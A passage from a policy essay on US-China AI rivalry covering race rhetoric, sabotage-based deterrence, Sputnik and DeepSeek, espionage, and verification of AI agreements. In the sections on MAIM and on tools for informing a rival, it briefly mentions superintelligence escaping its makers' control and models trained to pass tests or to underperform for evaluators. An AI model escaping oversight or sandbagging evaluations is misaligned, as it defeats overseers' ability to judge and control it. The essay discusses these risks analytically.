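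Chinese writing on the Pentagon describes both sides as competing. AI Catalog's *China and US Navigate AI Military Coopetition* relays an article from the website China-US Focus that calls AI "a new arena of China-U.S. military competition". President Xi Jinping has urged the Chinese armed forces to speed up their "intelligentization", the official word for bringing AI into warfare.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, worries less about any particular American system than about how each side will interpret the other. Xiao argues that talk of a race leads policymakers to see even precautions as hostile moves, an example of the security dilemma. A malfunctioning AI system may also look as if someone had ordered it to attack. According to another text from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, no major power wants to fall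 behind, but no country can manage the most serious risks alone.

Both of these texts are in English, come from one university and ask Americans to cooperate, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese generals expect. There is a little evidence that American rhetoric affects the Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

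### An AI Manhattan Project

In a 2024 report, seven years after Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found that the report cited no evidence for its claims that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The physicists who feared a German bomb in 1940 also had little evidence of German progress, but their country was already at war with Germany, and they had no sign that Germany wanted atomic energy mainly for its factories, as China appears to want AI.

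Mateusz separates the case for such a project into four claims: that AI could give one superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for that power to be the United States, that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing for it would be America's best choice even after other countries responded. The last claim depends most on beliefs about China. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that China will start a crash programme whatever America does, and that an American programme would make a Chinese one certain. The American programme would then have a 70 per cent chance of creating the competitor it was supposed to beat. Supporters of the project usually assume that China will race anyway, in which case an American programme would not create a new competitor.

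*The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions used to support an American superintelligence project also imply that China has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A supporter can avoid this conclusion by arguing that China would not notice in time or would not dare to attack, but either answer needs evidence about China.

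### Resistance to safety rules

In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) records that supporters of the ban said the country would otherwise lose the race to China. OpenAI advised the Trump administration that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

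David Sacks said that R1, a strong model from DeepSeek, proved Trump right to have cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, because the order had hampered American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump cancelled the order, so the model could not have prompted the decision, although Sacks could still argue that it turned out to support it.

The argument also assumes that China does not regulate its own companies. Schmidt said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". Graylin replies that China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world and that its government reviews models before public release. That is a fair answer to the claim that any rule is fatal, but it does not show that China checks for the dangers SB 1047 targeted, since a government can review models for other reasons.

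Abiri asks whether deregulation would produce a lasting lead, and thinks it would not, because the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Such percentages are a poor measure of time, but the same question applies to a lead measured in months. A three-week safety test would use up less than a fifth of a four-month lead, even if all other work stopped during the test. Anyone opposing safety rules would have to show that the rules cause a much longer delay, or that a lead of three months and a week is far more dangerous than one of four months.

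Officials who boast of a large lead also don't behave like the careful front-runner in the 2013 race model. Brookings notes that the Trump administration often cites the race as a reason to limit regulation of AI companies, although the president says America is far ahead. These statements fit two explanations. The president may regard a Chinese victory as so terrible that no lead is large enough, which would be high enmity in the model's terms. Or officials may want fewer rules for other reasons and find China a convenient argument.

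### Faster military use

The AI Acceleration Strategy, which Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, argues that "speed wins" and that delay is the greater risk. The Cipher Brief also sees a need for urgency, arguing that China could put its technology companies to work for its armed forces "tomorrow", while the United States would have to pass a bill first.

Some evidence suggests that the American armed forces are slow to adopt new AI models. Graylin writes that a model can take more than 12 months to win approval for classified work. He cites reports that the planners of recent American operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model then 20 months old. The approval process was too slow to keep up with newer models, and the consumer version's standard safety guardrails had to be removed first. Graylin says that Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, but he gives no figure for those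 delays.

Even if this impression is correct, it does not settle whether the United States should cut testing. Militaries test systems partly to find faults that would hurt the side using them, and China's armed forces would suffer from such faults too. If they are adopting AI carelessly, copying them is unlikely to make the United States safer. Graylin himself opposes the arms-race view, but people who want to cut testing can use his account of American delays to support their case.

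### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Schmidt and Wang, who had both warned that America could lose to China, later joined the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in cautioning against trying to win outright. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence alone. The superintelligence might escape its makers' control and endanger everyone, or it might stay under control and leave other states at its owner's mercy. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say the world is already approaching it.

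They expect the threat to work because AI projects depend on large, fragile data centres. Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* describes how a state could escalate from spying on a rival's projects to secret cyber attacks that spoil training runs, then to more open attacks and, in the extreme case, to bombing data centres. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should; a person could accept the prediction and still find it frightening.

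Spying comes at the bottom of the ladder because nothing above it works without good information. Consider a state that must choose between restraint and a bid for dominance. Let G be its gain if the bid succeeds and D the damage that sabotage would do. Let q be the chance that its rival notices a bid and stops it, and f the chance that the rival attacks by mistake when there is no bid. Restraint is then the better choice if

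(q − f)·D > (1 − q)·G.

Suppose that G and D are equal and q is 0.7. If the rival seldom attacks by mistake (f is 0.1), the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.3, in units of G, so restraint is the better choice. If f rises to 0.5, the left side falls to 0.2 and the state does better by making its bid, even though the rival is still just as likely to stop it. Fear of sabotage therefore encourages restraint only if a state that holds back can expect to be left alone.

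A rival has to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary work, even though both may use the same chips in the same buildings. Tests of published models come too late, because the dangerous project is still unreleased. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable. It wants Washington to develop better ways of tracking the inputs to AGI, and to rehearse when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building it. The threat of sabotage makes tracking harder, because a state that fears an attack will hide or scatter its data centres.

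RAND researchers have been sceptical of MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines the proposal and its policy consequences. A later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls the idea useful and thought-provoking but says the basic threat is not credible, because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. That criticism applies more to destroying a rival's whole AI industry than to spoiling one training run. Still, a country that can only cause delays would have to keep attacking, and each attack might start a war.

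Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a gloomier result for a single round of the game. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, the two countries would have the most economic growth if both cooperated, but they sabotage each other. Hendrycks and his colleagues hope that states will hold back for fear of a response, but neither country can respond in a game with one move. Root's result therefore leaves open whether deterrence would work when countries can respond to each other.

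In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making America's AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes. This defence requires less knowledge of the rival, because a country that can survive a surprise has less need to know exactly when one is coming, though it still has to guess what kind of attack to prepare for.

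### What players do in games

Nobody has seen two states face each other over a nearly finished AGI, so researchers ask officials and experts to act out such crises. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes one of these games, Breakwater. Its results are provisional, as its subtitle is "Breakwater Game Overview and Initial Observations" (listed in RAND's *Abby Doll — Publications*).

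An earlier series of RAND exercises imagined that an AGI had just appeared. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players facing the same scenario gave the American government different advice depending on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

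The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested more directly how knowledge about a rival affects strategy. In early 2023 it ran crisis games as a randomised experiment, with players who had at least ten years' national security experience. It varied what the players knew about how far a rival great power had brought AI into its national security system. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

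The games' results count against the view that better information about a rival's AI will change what states do. But the games simulated a confrontation between nuclear powers, in which fear of nuclear war may have outweighed everything else. The players also did not decide how much to spend on safety during years of development, which is the choice that the race models describe. In early 2023 few officials had much experience of powerful AI, so many may not have known how to judge a rival that had more of it.

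## When knowing more makes the race closer

In the CSIS games, experienced players chose much the same strategies whatever they knew about a rival's AI. In 1957, however, accurate news of a Soviet advance made the competition with the United States more intense. The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on 4 October, and within a year the United States had created two new agencies and passed a law to train more scientists.

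If two rivals learn that they are level, they have no false belief about who is ahead for better information to correct. In the 2013 race model, they may then have the most to gain from a small cut in safety. The papers, code and spies that tell one side about the other can also help the weaker side catch up.

### What Sputnik revealed

The US and Soviet governments had both announced in the summer of 1955 that they would launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a programme of joint research that began in July 1957. In May 1955, the US National Security Council had noted that being first would bring prestige. According to NASA's *Announcement of first artificial satellite*, the council also wanted to establish "freedom of space", the principle that satellites may pass over any country. The Army could have launched a satellite about a year sooner with its existing Redstone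 rocket, but President Eisenhower's officials chose the Navy's Vanguard, which would carry better instruments.

American intelligence expected the Soviets to launch a satellite. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* traces the warnings from 1954 onwards. In December 1955 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they said it could happen that year. Soviet scientists talked about their plans in public, but it was hard to know how seriously to take them. When Leonid Sedov, a leading Soviet scientist, said in 1956 that his country might not be ready in time, CIA staff wondered whether he was trying to get the Americans to slow down.

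Ryan and Keeley conclude that there was no intelligence failure. Both worked for the CIA, as Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) notes, so they were judging their own employer. But they also quote more critical assessments from inside the agency. According to one review, the March 1957 estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. According to another, the CIA had said the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957 but had not predicted that they would.

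The documents suggest that senior officials knew Sputnik was coming and lacked only the launch date. This conflicts with the account of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write that Washington had underestimated Soviet progress and that Sputnik caught policymakers by surprise. According to NASA, the administration was surprised by how worried the public was.

The CIA had briefed only a few senior members of Congress about the satellite, and most Americans did not know it was coming. But they understood that a rocket able to reach orbit might also carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. On 9 October a reporter asked the president what he was going to do about the satellite and the Soviet missile test. Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that the two were "related only indirectly". He had better grounds for calm than he could share, since U-2 photographs indicated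 that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles. In November the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused.

The policy of calm did not last. The first Vanguard attempt failed in December, and an Army rocket launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958. Scientific American lists the larger changes that year: a new military research agency (later DARPA) in February, an act of Congress to train more scientists and engineers in September, and NASA in October. Eisenhower also agreed to spend more on defence than he thought necessary.

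Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik to illustrate their claim that close rivals race harder once each can see the other's capability. The United States and the Soviet Union were close, since their first launches came four months apart. But their governments had already known of each other's programmes for two years. Sputnik was news to voters, newspapers and Congress, and many of them concluded that the Soviets were far ahead, which was the mistake behind the supposed missile gap. The launch showed that one powerful rocket worked, and people guessed how many more there were. Publishing the U-2 evidence might have calmed them, so the episode partly supports telling the public more.

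Sputnik is evidence that a public success by one side can force a cautious leader on the other to speed up. Eisenhower had deliberately put science ahead of speed, but he could not hold to that choice once everyone knew the United States was second. Sputnik is weaker evidence about safety, because the extra haste mostly led to higher spending and some embarrassment.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

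The Chinese company DeepSeek caused a similar shock in January 2025, but this time outsiders could inspect what had been built. In late December, DeepSeek had published the weights of V3, a general-purpose model, with a detailed technical report. On 20 January it released R1, which, like OpenAI's o1, worked through a problem at length before answering. It published R1's weights under a licence that let anyone use and modify them, along with six smaller models trained on R1's answers.

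DeepSeek published a paper explaining the method. It had given the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for getting them right. With enough training, the model learned to reason for longer and correct itself. OpenAI had kept its own method secret and hidden most of o1's reasoning from users. DeepSeek's paper gave every other developer a method that worked, although the company kept back its training data and full training code.

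Outsiders could test R1's abilities within days. Before the end of January, researchers at Berkeley had spent about $30 on computing to reproduce a small version of the effect in a model that learned a number game, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had begun publicly trying to rebuild the whole method. The American government was slower, and its evaluator, CAISI, did not publish its evaluation of DeepSeek's models until the end of September.

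The claim about cost was harder to check. DeepSeek's technical report said that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many news stories omitted that qualification, and some gave the figure as the cost of R1.

Specialists could at least see whether the numbers were consistent. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

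6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

At a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 2.788 million chip-hours could supply roughly 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek needed to achieve only a third of that peak, which is believable. But the published files confirmed only the number of parameters. Outsiders had to trust DeepSeek's figures for tokens and chip-hours, and neither figure showed how many chips the company owned or what its failed experiments had cost. In September 2025 DeepSeek said that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000, another self-reported figure.

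On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors worried that AI developers might need far fewer chips. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman praised R1 and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs, and that the United States should keep its chip controls and enforce them better. Italy's data protection authority acted against the DeepSeek app, and several governments banned it from official devices. In February Xi Jinping included DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in a meeting with leading Chinese entrepreneurs.

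DeepSeek's release showed Americans that a Chinese company was closer to the leading developers than many had assumed. It also started a new exaggeration, that DeepSeek had done for under $6 million what cost American companies billions. Specialists could correct that within days, because DeepSeek's own report contained the necessary caveat. But Americans remained alarmed, because a Chinese developer was still not far behind the leaders despite the export controls.

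It is less clear that R1 made anyone move faster. Altman's promise is the most direct evidence, but OpenAI had said before R1 came out that its next reasoning model, o3-mini, was about two weeks away. The largest American investment plan of that month, the Stargate data-centre project, became public on 21 January, almost a week before the market panic. No company has said that it dropped a safety test because of R1, but a company would be unlikely to disclose such a decision.

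### Openness and the option to pause

R1 spread a method as well as news of a capability. Nick Bostrom had warned about this effect in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017). He argues that if developers share their science and source code, they will all have the same algorithms near the end of a race and differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

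A close race makes it harder to use safety measures that delay an AI system or make it worse at its job. Bostrom imagines that the controls for an advanced AI depend on its details, so developers can finish them only after the rest of the system works, and that this takes six months. A developer nine months ahead could do the work and still be first, but one four months ahead would lose its lead. The lags that evaluators published in 2026 mostly fall between four and nine months. Similarly, if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a long lead can use it without falling behind, even for a while.

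The number of competitors matters too, because one reckless developer can cause a disaster. If each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent with two developers and 65 per cent with ten. Bostrom adds that developers who share code may build systems with the same hidden flaw, so having many AIs would offer less protection than it seems to.

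This argument is strongest when the leader is ahead because of its ideas. If it also has much more computing power, as American companies do, it can publish its methods and keep part of its lead. Bostrom thinks that openness long before the dangerous stage may do little harm, because the information would have spread anyway. A developer could in theory start out open and become secretive later, but rivals who expected this would have no reason to treat its early openness as a promise to share the benefits.

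Bostrom is much less sure about revealing capabilities, which can be done without publishing code. He accepts the finding of his own 2013 model that it might worsen a race, but he also thinks it would help governments and the public prepare, and could lead to more safety work if the risk proved serious.

He sees little reason not to share safety techniques, provided that doing so does not give away too much else. Outsiders are especially useful for checking safety, because a developer can easily fool itself about whether its system is safe, whereas customers and benchmarks soon show whether it is capable. The condition on sharing matters because some safety work also makes AI more useful. Training models on human judgements of their answers, for example, made them better at following instructions and so easier to sell.

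Openness about goals can reduce enmity between rivals. A state that expects to share in the benefits if its rival wins has less reason to take risks to win. Bostrom suggests joint research, shared ownership and pledges to develop advanced AI for the common good. Companies could do most of this fairly easily, but the US and Chinese governments would find it much harder, and each would have to decide whether to believe the other's pledge.

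### What spies bring home

Governments can spy on a rival instead of waiting for it to publish. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the Manhattan Project to argue that spying will probably make an AI race more dangerous. Soviet agents sent home about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which helped to convince Moscow that the design was not an American trick. The Soviets copied it for their test of August 1949.

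The historian David Holloway estimates that without spies the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that spying saved the Soviets much time, because they checked everything so laboriously, but he agrees that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. The Soviets also learned from what the Americans published. A few days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out many technical details. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve, and knowing which routes had worked was valuable even without the details.

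According to the essay, espionage is likely to inform rivals about each other, reduce the leader's advantage and make the two sides more hostile. In the 2013 model, each of these can raise the risk. Hostility may be the most lasting effect. The exposure of the spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have made the United States less likely to hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body. The essay notes Stafford and colleagues' finding that a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one, but suggests that the added hostility would usually outweigh this benefit.

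In a comment under the essay, a reader objects that a leader that doesn't know it is ahead has little reason to use its lead to work on safety. The same objection applies to export controls. Spying can show a leader that it is ahead. For example, satellite photographs ended belief in the missile gap without teaching the Americans anything about building missiles.

The effect of spying on a race therefore depends largely on who is spying and what they take. A leader that spies on a weaker rival can learn the size of its lead without reducing it, but a weaker state that steals designs narrows the gap, whether or not it wanted to measure it. An intruder in an AI laboratory's network could do both on the same day, by finding an unreleased model's test scores and copying its weights. Stolen weights are more useful than a stolen bomb design, because the Soviets still had to make plutonium, while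 a thief with enough chips can run the model at once. According to the essay, an experienced researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying is harder to steal, because it isn't stored in a file.

### South Africa's hidden bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite South Africa as a case where secrecy avoided a race. South Africa pursued nuclear weapons from 1971 and put concealment ahead of speed. It finished its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, then dismantled them all. The United States stopped supplying nuclear fuel, and other foreign governments were also suspicious, but they did not know how far the programme had got. On this account, they therefore responded moderately and no race followed, even though South Africa was on bad terms with both superpowers.

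The paper wrongly calls the first South African weapon thermonuclear. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to start a fusion reaction. South Africa built only gun-type fission bombs, the simplest kind. In a gun-type bomb, like the one dropped on Hiroshima, an explosive charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and together they are large enough for a chain reaction.

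The mistake matters because the simple design made secrecy easier. The Americans trusted the gun-type bomb enough to use it at Hiroshima without a full test, and South Africa could likewise build its weapons without a nuclear explosion that might reveal them. A first hydrogen bomb would almost certainly have needed tests. An AI laboratory is closer to South Africa's position, because it can train and test a powerful model without showing it to outsiders.

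In August 1977, however, a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and Moscow told Washington. The two superpowers and France put pressure on South Africa, which abandoned its preparations there. The discovery led Cold War rivals to work together to restrain the programme, although President F. W. de Klerk did not admit until March 1993 that the bombs had existed.

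It is also unclear who would have raced against South Africa if it had announced its weapons. The superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads between them and did not need more to counter South Africa's six. Neighbours such as Angola and Mozambique had reason to be afraid but could not build a bomb. An announcement seems more likely to have led to tougher sanctions, or perhaps an attack, than to a race. Secrecy probably protected the programme from outside interference, but that does not show that it would calm two nearly level rivals, such as the United States and the Soviet Union in 1957.

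### What each kind of disclosure is likely to do

A state can reveal one thing about its programme and hide the rest, and the effects depend largely on which thing it reveals. The table lists the most likely effects if the rival believes what it learns. These are judgements based on the models and a few cases, and the column for distant rivals assumes that both sides can see the gap between them.

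| What a state reveals | If the rivals are close | If they are far apart |
|---|---|---|
| That a programme exists | May set off a race, especially if the public learns of it suddenly | May lead the stronger side to press the weaker one to stop, or give the weaker side a reason to start |
| How capable it is | Gives both sides a reason to cut safety if a small lead is likely to win | Lets the leader take more care, though a desperate laggard may gamble |
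| Its methods | Helps each side to judge the other, but keeps the gap small and leaves little time to pause | Helps the laggard to catch up and so shortens the leader's advantage |
| Its aims | Lowers the pressure if the aims are tolerable, and raises it if they are hostile | May persuade the laggard that losing would be bearable, so that it has less reason to gamble |
| Its safety practice | Lets both sides use the same precautions, but may show a reckless rival that the other is moving slowly | Helps the laggard to avoid accidents, with some risk of improving its capability too |

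## Ways to inform a rival without handing over the technology

A government that wants to calm a rival has to prove its claims, because a government with something to hide would make the same ones. Proof usually means letting the rival inspect something, and inspectors also see things they didn't come to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

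### What inspectors see besides the weapons

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed the suspension. The inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

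Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman reply that American investigators did prove it after the invasion, at modest cost and despite an insurgency, so enough access would have settled the question. But the investigators got that access only because Saddam had lost power, which was what he had feared.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. If future gains count as much as present ones, an agreement deters cheating when

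[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·S ≥ λ·G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the agreement, which a cheat loses when caught. G is the gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. If S is 5, G is 20, k is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, the watcher must detect at least 63 per cent of attempts that have not yet succeeded. If the cheat can work faster, so that λ is 0.25, the watcher must detect at least 87 per cent.

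The agreement must also be safe for the state being inspected. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the agreement. If that level is τ = 0.7, an agreement is possible in the slower case but not in the faster one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

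Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes that the watcher may miss a violation but never sees one that isn't there, whereas an AI accident can look like a hostile act. It also assumes that everyone knows at once when a secret attempt has succeeded, but a developer can keep a powerful new AI system secret by running it only on its own servers.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. Satellites could not track these missiles because they were small and mobile. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive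 factories. In the second round, the Americans designed a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide its waste and incompetence.

Some arms limits can be enforced without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers restricted large warships by treaty and relied on spies and newspapers to catch cheats, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain also resisted inspections of its air and land forces for fear of what they would reveal. The Admiralty admitted that some stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long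 as other countries did not know. A country short of AI chips might refuse inspectors for the same reason, and its rival might then assume it was hiding strength.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

Large data centres are easy to see from above, so satellite pictures might let two states limit the number or size of such sites without inspections. The pictures would not show what the chips inside were doing, including whether the work was military or civilian. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states may want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

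An inspector would have to account for the chips' time quite precisely. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 60 days. A data centre with the same number of chips could claim to be serving customers, secretly give a fifth of its computing to training, and produce such a model in 300 days. An inspector who could measure the centre's activity only to within 20 per cent would miss the training.

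One possible check is to repeat some of the work. The developer would keep its training data and save a copy of the model at regular intervals. An inspector would choose a few intervals at random, rerun them, and see whether each saved copy led to the next. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the inspector reruns n of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

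If one interval in twenty is false, 20 reruns have a 64 per cent chance of detecting the deception, and 50 reruns have a 92 per cent chance. But reruns test only the work that the developer has declared, so they would not detect a secret data centre.

The check also requires the developer to show the inspector its model and its data, the things a rival would most like to steal. Inspectors walking through the building would learn how to sabotage it, and the advocates of deterrence by sabotage expect states to use such knowledge. The INF sensor suggests that it would be better to build equipment that reports a single fact. A sealed device might report only whether more than an agreed number of chips had worked on one training job. Both governments would have to trust the device, but each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

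Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. This removes the trade-off in principle, but both sides must believe the third party is competent and impartial. The current outside evaluators of models, CAISI and AISI, belong to the American government and one of its closest allies, so China would probably not accept them in this role. The AI commitments Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 include no inspection of chips or data centres.

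### Tools that ask for less

States can also inform each other without admitting foreigners to their facilities. The table compares the main tools, including the more intrusive ones.

| Tool | What the rival can learn | What the state risks | How a state could deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert meetings | Which dangers the other side worries about and what it means by its terms | A speaker may give away unpublished work | It sends people who know nothing about its secret programmes |
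| Incident notices | That a particular system went wrong, and where | The notice may expose a weakness or embarrass a company | It calls an attack an accident, or reports only trivial incidents |
| Exchange of testing methods | Which dangers the other side checks for, and how | Developers can train models to pass, and some tests teach methods of attack | It tests only the models that it plans to publish |
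| Outside evaluation | What one model can do and what it refuses | The evaluator may copy the model or learn its weak points | It submits a weaker version, or one trained to underperform |
| Verification of chip use | Roughly how much training is going on | Inspectors may learn trade secrets and how to attack the site | It uses undeclared chips, or disguises training as work for customers |

Meetings are the easiest option to arrange, and they might prevent some mistakes like those Americans made about Soviet cybernetics. In an article by VOA, the US international broadcaster, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Such a conversation can correct an honest misunderstanding, but it gives a suspicious government little reason to change its mind, because the other side's experts may be badly informed even if they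 are sincere.

Exchanging testing methods could do more, since each side could run the other's tests on its own models without showing the models to anyone. But each side would have to publish honest results, and a test of whether a model can break into a power station would also help anyone trying to build a model that can. Governments could start with tests of reliability, such as whether a model stays within the limits its operator has set, because these give away less about how to carry out an attack.

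Outside evaluation works well once a model's weights are published, as with GLM-5.2, and less well before then, as with Kimi K3. A treaty on dangerous models would also have to cover models that developers never intend to publish, and evaluators of those models depend even more on the developer's cooperation.

### What Washington and Beijing announced in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs both described the aim as a constructive "relationship of strategic stability". On 14 May, the news site TechCentral ran the headline *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. Specialists whom Stanford's DigiChina project consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what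 they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced consultation channels would achieve.

Formal talks on AI took longer. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters first reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an official dialogue. Chinese and American teams discussed AI in September during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

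President Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published their accounts of the visit's results on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the State Council said it would take place in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

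The difference in names could cause confusion. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, but researchers use it more narrowly. In their sense, an ordinary AI system that broke into a foreign hospital would not count as an "SI incident". The two governments presumably mean the same thing, but the people who operate the channel will need a written definition.

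On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against overestimating how far their interests coincide.

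Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which uses the official Chinese account, reports that Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

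The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Volný, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers many more operations and is much vaguer. He did not make clear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone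 would monitor compliance.

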